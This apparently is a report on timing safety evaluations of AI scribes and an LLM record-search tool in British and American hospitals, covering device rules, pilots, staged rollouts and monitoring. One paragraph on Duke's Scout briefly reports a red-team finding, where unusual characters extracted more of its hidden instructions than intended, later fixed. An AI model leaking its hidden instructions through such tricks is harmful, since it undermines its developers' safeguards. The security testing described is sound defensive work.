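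At that point the tool saves each clinician $72 a week. If it is flawed, the net loss is $408 a week, or about $21,000 a year, for each clinician. With a 25% chance of a flaw, a test result that kept everyone from using a flawed tool would be worth about $5.3 million on average. A result that arrives after some clinicians have started using it is worth less if they don't stop.

| Clinicians already using the tool | Value of the result if all users would stop | If half would stop | If none would stop |
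|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $5.3 million | $5.3 million | $5.3 million |
| 25% | $5.3 million | $4.6 million | $4.0 million |
| 50% | $5.3 million | $4.0 million | $2.7 million |
| 75% | $5.3 million | $3.3 million | $1.3 million |
| 90% | $5.3 million | $2.9 million | $0.5 million |

The values cover only the year after the result, so they exclude earlier harm, which the test cannot prevent even if everyone then stops using the tool immediately. If half the clinicians had been using it for an average of three months, that earlier harm would average about $0.7 million.

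Adoption can reach the lower rows quickly, as it did among the doctors Aslim and colleagues studied. A hospital that pays for a scribe can switch it off for everyone, so that scribe belongs near the left-hand column. With unapproved tools, the hospital may not know whom to warn. An EHR belongs near the right-hand column.

A fast but imperfect test can therefore be worth more than a thorough one that arrives late. A quick test that catches half of flawed tools before anyone starts using them would prevent half of the harm on average. If no users would stop after a bad result, the quick test prevents more harm than the perfect test in month 6 once about 44% of clinicians are using the tool by then. If half of the users would stop, that threshold rises to about 80%.

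## Ways of timing safety evaluation, and how they have worked

A study of an AI scribe in ordinary use can take a year from start to publication, and by then half the clinicians who could use the product may have tried it. Health authorities and hospitals have tried to get evidence sooner, or to delay adoption until they have it. Britain required makers to register scribes before sale, then largely dropped the requirement. In the United States, when a scribe is evaluated depends mostly on the hospital.

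### How late results arrive

An NHS care system in the English Midlands piloted a scribe connected to the EHR from May to September 2025. *The Regional Implementation of an Electronic Health Record–Integrated Ambient Scribe* reports an evaluation that Cresswell, Rose and colleagues carried out during the pilot. They submitted the paper on 25 November 2025, a journal accepted it on 22 April 2026, and it appeared on 29 May. The results came out eight months after the pilot ended, and peer review and revision took five of those months.

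Meanwhile, the share of British GPs using scribes seems to have risen from 14% to about 40%. NHS England published a national list of 19 suppliers on 16 January 2026, more than four months before the results appeared, and urged NHS organisations to use it (*NHS backs AI notetaking to free up more face-to-face care*, 2026).

Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville, Tennessee, could measure uptake more exactly because it knew how many clinicians had access. It turned on a Microsoft scribe for more than 2,400 clinicians on 15 January 2025, according to *Enterprise-wide simultaneous deployment of ambient scribe technology* (Wright, Nall and colleagues, 2025). The number of users reached 233 that day and passed 1,000 by the end of February. By 31 March, 1,223 clinicians had used the scribe, about half of those eligible. The paper came out seven months later, on 31 October.

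Hospitals that run these studies can learn from them before publication. Vanderbilt could follow its own usage figures, and the managers of the Midlands pilot worked with the researchers throughout. The publication delay mainly affects other hospitals deciding whether to buy the same kind of product. A short public summary at the end of each pilot would remove most of that delay.

Late results may also describe software that has since changed. Duke University Health System in North Carolina ran a randomised trial of Scout, a tool that uses a language model to search and summarise a patient's record, from September to December 2025. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that between the trial and July 2026, when all of Duke's doctors could get access, Scout's developers changed how it handled drug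 doses, when it checked for supporting evidence and how far back it could search by default.

### Device registration in Britain

On 27 April 2025, NHS England issued guidance that brought many scribes under the rules for medical devices. According to Sinclair McAusland's *AI-Enabled Ambient Scribing in Healthcare*, a scribe counted as a device if it produced summaries for a medical purpose. To join the later national list, suppliers had to hold Class I device registration, according to NHS England's *Supplier Ambient Voice Technology (AVT) Self Certified Registry*. They also needed a current assessment against the NHS's criteria for digital technology and evidence of benefit in the NHS, which could be a case study.

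Makers of Class I devices, the lowest-risk class, certify their own products, and only devices in Class IIa or above need certification by an outside body, according to *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026), guidance from the MHRA, the British medicines and devices regulator. Registration therefore didn't require anyone outside the company to test the accuracy of the notes.

Suppliers still had to do a lot of work to meet the requirement. York (2026), in *MHRA Ambient Voice Technology Guidance 2026*, writing for a compliance consultancy, says that products the NHS had used for years suddenly broke its rules, because NHS England gave no warning or time to adapt. Suppliers rushed to set up quality systems and write technical files. Many NHS leaders then doubted the quality of this work, and some people called for an end to self-certification of devices.

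Self-certification also depends on makers recognising that the rules apply to them. *AI Scribes Facing Strict Medical Device Rules* (Yesil, 2026) reports that Australia's device regulator examined 12 scribes and found that eight had functions that made them medical devices. No supplier had registered its product as one. The suppliers had relied on standard disclaimers.

On 29 July 2026, Britain narrowed its rule. Under the MHRA guidance, a scribe is not a device if its maker intends it only to transcribe or summarise a conversation, draft letters, or suggest billing and diagnosis codes for terms that someone actually used. It becomes a device if it suggests diagnoses or treatments, or orders tests without a clinician's approval. The maker's advertising also counts, so a scribe whose maker claims that it "guides diagnosis" is a device, even if a scribe that works identically but is sold without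 that claim is not. York reports that NHS England adopted the guidance at once and that its list no longer requires every supplier to show device registration.

The Royal College of Physicians, which represents doctors, objected. *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision* argues that a scribe does more than record, because it selects which information is important enough to include in a summary. If the summary omits something relevant, the next doctor may make a different decision. The college also expects clinicians and hospitals to bear more of the responsibility for such errors, now that the device rules don't cover the scribe's maker.

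### The case for lighter rules

Supporters of the change argue that strict rules can also harm patients. York describes regulation as a balance between safety and access, and says too much regulation leaves clinicians without tools they need. York's firm sells help with device registration, so a narrower rule doesn't obviously serve its interests. The industry body techUK welcomed the clarity of the new guidance in *Ambient voice technology regulation* (2026).

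The regulator bases its reasoning on what a product is for. A scribe's summary of a meeting between doctors may help with a diagnosis, as a digital copy of a textbook does, but neither makes the diagnosis. On this view, regulators should concentrate on software that recommends or acts. This approach also lets suppliers avoid the cost of registering products that only do paperwork.

This is a good argument against registering every scribe, but it doesn't settle who should check the notes. The college's example of an omitted fact is realistic, since omissions are among scribes' most common errors. But Class I registration would not have caught them, because it includes no independent test of accuracy. By not requiring registration for every scribe, Britain gave up some control over the makers.

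All the MHRA's examples of scribes that are not medical devices present their output to a clinician for review. The safety of the lighter rule therefore depends on that review, which doctors may do less carefully when they are busy.

The rules may change again. *UK Government Backs Plan for Healthcare AI Regulation* (Robinson, 2026) reports that a national commission on AI in health care published 44 recommendations on 10 September 2026, and that the government accepted all of them.

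### Official pressure to adopt

The British government encouraged adoption while the rules were still changing. In April 2025 it said new guidance would encourage the use of scribes in hospitals and GP surgeries. NHS England says the NHS's three-year planning framework directs organisations to deploy them "at pace". This is mainly an instruction, without the payments for each user that the HITECH Act provided. Each NHS body chooses and buys its own product.

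NHS England leaves most of the checking of AI scribes to hospitals and practices. Its *Ambient Voice Technology Self-Certified Supplier Registry* had grown to 30 suppliers by 8 October 2026. Hospitals were told to adopt scribes before all the advice on checking them was available. NHS England's *Adopting ambient scribing products in health and care settings* lists guidance on evaluating and monitoring scribes among the documents still to come during 2026 and 2027.

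In its January announcement, NHS England supported the policy with a study of more than 17,000 patient encounters at nine London sites. Appointments were 8.2% shorter with a scribe, or a minute and a half based on the times Cresswell and colleagues cite. Clinicians spent 23.5% more time interacting directly with patients, and emergency departments saw 13.4% more patients per shift. These results are useful, but none measures errors in the notes.

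In November 2026, *Ambient Voice Technology (AVT)*, by the NHS innovation body Health Innovation West Midlands, still described the effects of AI scribes on cost and safety as "not well understood".

One clear justification for national action was that clinicians were not waiting for it. The official in charge of clinical information called the supplier list a "tactical response" to existing use, according to Digital Health's *NHSE to launch national ambient voice technologies registry*. Before the Midlands pilot, many clinicians there were already using scribes informally and pasting the output into patients' records. Cresswell and colleagues report that vendors were offering clinicians free use to build support before hospitals decided what to buy. A strict rule for approved scribes could have pushed more clinicians toward unapproved ones.

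### What the Midlands pilot found

Cresswell and colleagues collected data from 45 people, including managers, vendors, doctors and secretaries, and watched consultations for 16 hours. Many clinicians liked being able to look at the patient instead of the keyboard. But the AI notes often contained inaccuracies, left out drug doses or important history, and included irrelevant detail. One GP needed five minutes to read what had happened at the last consultation, compared with 20 seconds for the GP's own brief notes.

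Some of the work moved to other people or other times. Secretaries had to correct and rearrange the output, and participants reported no material time savings overall. Some GPs and their staff stopped using the scribe before the pilot ended. Most participants were optimistic about the technology's future, but none supported introducing that product everywhere at that stage.

A laboratory test of the scribe would have missed much of this. GPs already wrote short notes during the consultation, so the scribe could save them little time, while hospital doctors wanted more detail. One practice secretary described perhaps 50 kinds of referral form, which the scribe could not fill in. Testers can count missing doses using recorded conversations, but they have to try a product in a GP surgery to find out whether it suits the work there.

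The study was small, and the researchers followed up only about a month after people started using the scribe, so it can't show whether the difficulties would have passed. It also didn't count errors per note. It produced a usable warning, but hospitals outside the pilot may not have seen it in time. Seven weeks after the study was published, *Bringing AI-Powered Voice Technology to NHS Frontline Care* (Robinson, 2026) reported that NHS England's Midlands region had chosen Heidi as its sole supplier of scribes. The study doesn't name the product it evaluated, so its findings may or may not apply to Heidi.

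### American rules leave the timing to hospitals

Much of the AI that American clinicians use every day falls outside FDA review, and the Joint Commission's AI certificate is optional. The federal government also doesn't pay providers to adopt AI, so it can't require a test as a condition of such payments.

An American hospital can therefore test a tool for a year before opening it to everyone, or not at all. Duke and Vanderbilt both tested first and took about ten months to go from first use to general access, but they organised those months and the launch very differently.

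| | Duke | Vanderbilt |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | Scout, which searches and summarises records | Microsoft scribe, which drafts notes |
| First use in a trial or pilot | September 2025 | March 2024 |
| Testing before general access | Randomised trial, limited launch, security and governance review | Eight-month pilot with about 90 clinicians |
| General access | 9 July 2026 | 15 January 2025 |
| Eligible at launch | 8,306 accounts | More than 2,400 clinicians |
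| Training | Required, about 11 minutes | Optional |
| Share of eligible who had used it | About 25% after four weeks | About 50% after eleven weeks |

The difference in uptake doesn't show that required training slows adoption, because a scribe and a search tool appeal to different people and the two figures cover different periods.

### Staged access at Duke

Scout answers questions about a single patient's record and links each claim to its source. In the trial, it cut the time clinicians needed for a task by 37.6%, without a loss of accuracy beyond the margin set in advance. Reviewers also checked 187 of its claims and found none that were made up. This is encouraging but far from conclusive, because a tool with 1% of its claims made up would still have about a 15% chance of passing such a check. Duke's innovation institute built Scout, runs it and paid for the study, so an independent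 test would be more convincing.

Each later stage uncovered a different problem. From January to April 2026, security staff tried and failed to extract one patient's data while working in another patient's record. But they found that a trick with unusual characters could reveal more of Scout's hidden instructions than its developers intended. The developers fixed this before the wider launch.

In April, clinicians testing a discharge summary noticed that Scout sometimes misread written descriptions of drug doses and added them up wrongly. The results looked plausible, so only someone who knew how doctors write prescriptions could spot the error. The developers told Scout to copy drug information word for word and never calculate doses. According to Yeh and colleagues, none of these errors entered a patient's chart.

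In May, the developers found that one of Scout's components could fail partway through a search, after Scout had already checked that it had evidence. Scout could then, at least in principle, answer without evidence. By then, several hundred people were using Scout under the research protocol. If Duke had opened it to everyone straight after the trial, thousands might have been using it.

Staged access limited how many people used Scout. In the ten months before the general launch, 867 people tried it, or about three new users a day. In the next 29 days, 1,768 more did, or about 61 a day. A hospital that controls access to a tool can therefore keep use low while it looks for faults, much as some economic models recommend.

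Duke also gained a checkpoint by requiring training before access. About a third of those eligible completed the course by early August, and 78% of them then used Scout. But nobody measured whether people who took the course caught more errors, and an 11-minute course is unlikely to do more than the 20 hours of training that failed to prevent automation bias in the Pakistan trial.

The model cost an estimated $131,000 for about 80,000 tasks over 11 months, not counting staff or other infrastructure. Most of Duke's clinicians also had to wait six months after the trial for the time savings. If the trial's estimate holds in ordinary work, a search that took a clinician ten minutes could have taken just over six.

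### More evidence for wider use

Duke also requires more evidence as users share saved instructions, such as a request for a discharge summary, with more people. The requirements increase in these steps:

| People using a saved request | Evidence required |
|---|---|
| 1 | The user checks each answer |
| About 1–5 | More than 85% success for accuracy, completeness and relevance in at least five patient cases |
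| About 6–20 | At least 30 evaluated runs, including a check of safety |
| Everyone who needs it | Central approval and continuing automated checks |

The first tests are quick but weak. With only five cases, a request has to succeed in all of them, because four out of five is 80%, which is below the pass mark. A request that fails one time in ten would still pass the test about 59% of the time. The 30-run test is better at catching errors. If 5% of answers contain a serious error, 30 runs have a 79% chance of including at least one.

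Only two of 752 saved requests had completed central approval by the end of the study. This system covers only saved requests, which accounted for 19% of Scout's tasks. For the rest, Duke relies on each user to check the answer. Yeh and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has independently validated the thresholds.

Even so, the principle is sensible. Testing every request as thoroughly as a system-wide tool would be too expensive, and might lead people to keep their instructions in private documents where nobody could check them. Yeh and colleagues say that restrictions led people to do this.

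### One launch day at Vanderbilt

Vanderbilt considered releasing its scribe clinic by clinic so that staff could improve it with a smaller group, but it worried about losing momentum and delaying the benefits. The hospital had bought a licence for everyone, so extra users cost nothing. It chose a single launch day and put instructions on a website.

The launch went smoothly. Clinicians sent only 34 requests about the scribe to the help desk in the study period, and the live webinars and customisation sessions drew 25 participants in total. Among the 209 users who answered a survey, 79% said documentation had improved and 9% said it had got worse. Some complained of errors that needed frequent, substantial editing. Only 22% of those invited responded, and Wright and colleagues did not survey people who had never tried the scribe.

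Some clinicians never tried the tool because they lacked the time to set it up, which suggests that overload can also slow adoption. The hospital didn't report how many people gave this reason.

Vanderbilt launched the AI scribe everywhere at once, which left it without a comparison group. If it had opened the scribe to half its clinics in January and the other half in April, it could have compared the two groups' notes, working hours and safety reports at little extra cost. Vanderbilt also covered about 40% of the AI scribe's cost by ending contracts with virtual scribe services and relying less on in-person scribes. This made the decision harder to reverse, because switching the software off would leave some doctors with less help than they had before.

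### Retesting after updates

A scribe that passes a test in January may run on a different language model in June. Britain's medical device regulator, the MHRA, expects makers to consider with every change whether their product has become a medical device. *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), a joint letter from NHS England and the MHRA, also tells hospitals to get contracts that let them monitor performance and manage changes, including when the supplier updates the AI model.

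A legal review of an update does not test its accuracy. An update changes a scribe's legal status if it adds treatment suggestions, but not if it makes the scribe omit more allergies. A contractual right to investigate is useful only if the hospital then checks some notes.

Duke added two routine checks after finding the fault in May. Before every new release, automated tests confirm that Scout can't give an answer without evidence. These tests are easy to repeat, but they catch only faults that someone has already thought of. Duke also logs each response, so staff can rerun old requests on a new model and identify who received a faulty answer.

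Retesting a scribe would not have to take much staff time either. To have an 80% chance of noticing that an update had doubled serious errors, from the 5.3% of drafts found at Davis to 10.6%, a hospital would need to check about 410 drafts from each version. At Davis, doctors took a median of 38 seconds to fill in the form for one draft, so the 820 forms would take a little under nine hours. Comparing each draft with a recording would be more reliable but, at ten minutes each, would take about 137 hours. A large hospital could spare the time for a major update, but a GP surgery could not.

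Strict retesting can also frustrate users. In the Midlands pilot, clinicians wanted to adjust the instructions that shaped their letters, but the supplier had to validate and test every change to the connected scribe. Cresswell and colleagues found that this caused delays and left users with even less time. Clinicians who had used a separate scribe, which they could adjust themselves, generally preferred it. If a hospital takes weeks to approve a small change, its staff may go back to using untested tools.

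### Monitoring in ordinary use

Monitoring has to catch problems that earlier tests miss, but hospitals often rely on staff to report them. Vanderbilt, for example, used its existing help desk and incident reports, and identified no safety events related to the scribe during the study period.

That result is less reassuring than it sounds, because a safe scribe and one whose errors nobody notices look the same in a system that depends on reports. Vanderbilt has about 3.2 million visits a year, or 61,500 a week, and by the end of March clinicians used the scribe for a fifth of visit notes. If each visit produced one note, that is roughly 12,000 notes a week. If serious errors were as common as at Davis, about 650 of those drafts would have contained one. Clinicians may have corrected most of them before signing, and Vanderbilt's scribe may have been better.

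NHS England asks more of hospitals, which should audit notes themselves and also check whether the scribe works well for people with different accents. The July letter adds automation bias to the risks that hospital boards should consider. These are the right things to check, but the organisations responsible for checking them have also been told to adopt scribes quickly.

Duke replaced informal complaints with a reporting form inside Scout because it could not sort problems quickly enough through the old channels as use grew. In Duke's logs, a fifth of users accounted for 59% of tasks, so a small number of people could be responsible for most of the errors that get through, and checks could focus on them. Even Duke did not compile a complete record of incidents, because it had other priorities during the rollout, and it did not establish Scout's effect on patient safety. Hospitals with fewer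 staff are unlikely to do better unless someone requires or pays for this work.

### Developers' own waiting periods

Some developers of the underlying models have started to delay their own work. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, argues that the industry should slow down enough to build AI safely, but that stopping is neither feasible nor desirable. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the state of the art before using it in research to make future models more capable. The company also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and make the model's behaviour more reliable. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the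 Frontier, Part 2"*, calls the essay a step in the right direction but favours pausing AI research and development as soon as possible to seek an international agreement. The 14-day wait applies to Anthropic's own research, so it doesn't give hospitals extra time to test a product built on the model. Two weeks would also be too short to find faults like Scout's, which emerged seven or eight months into the trial.
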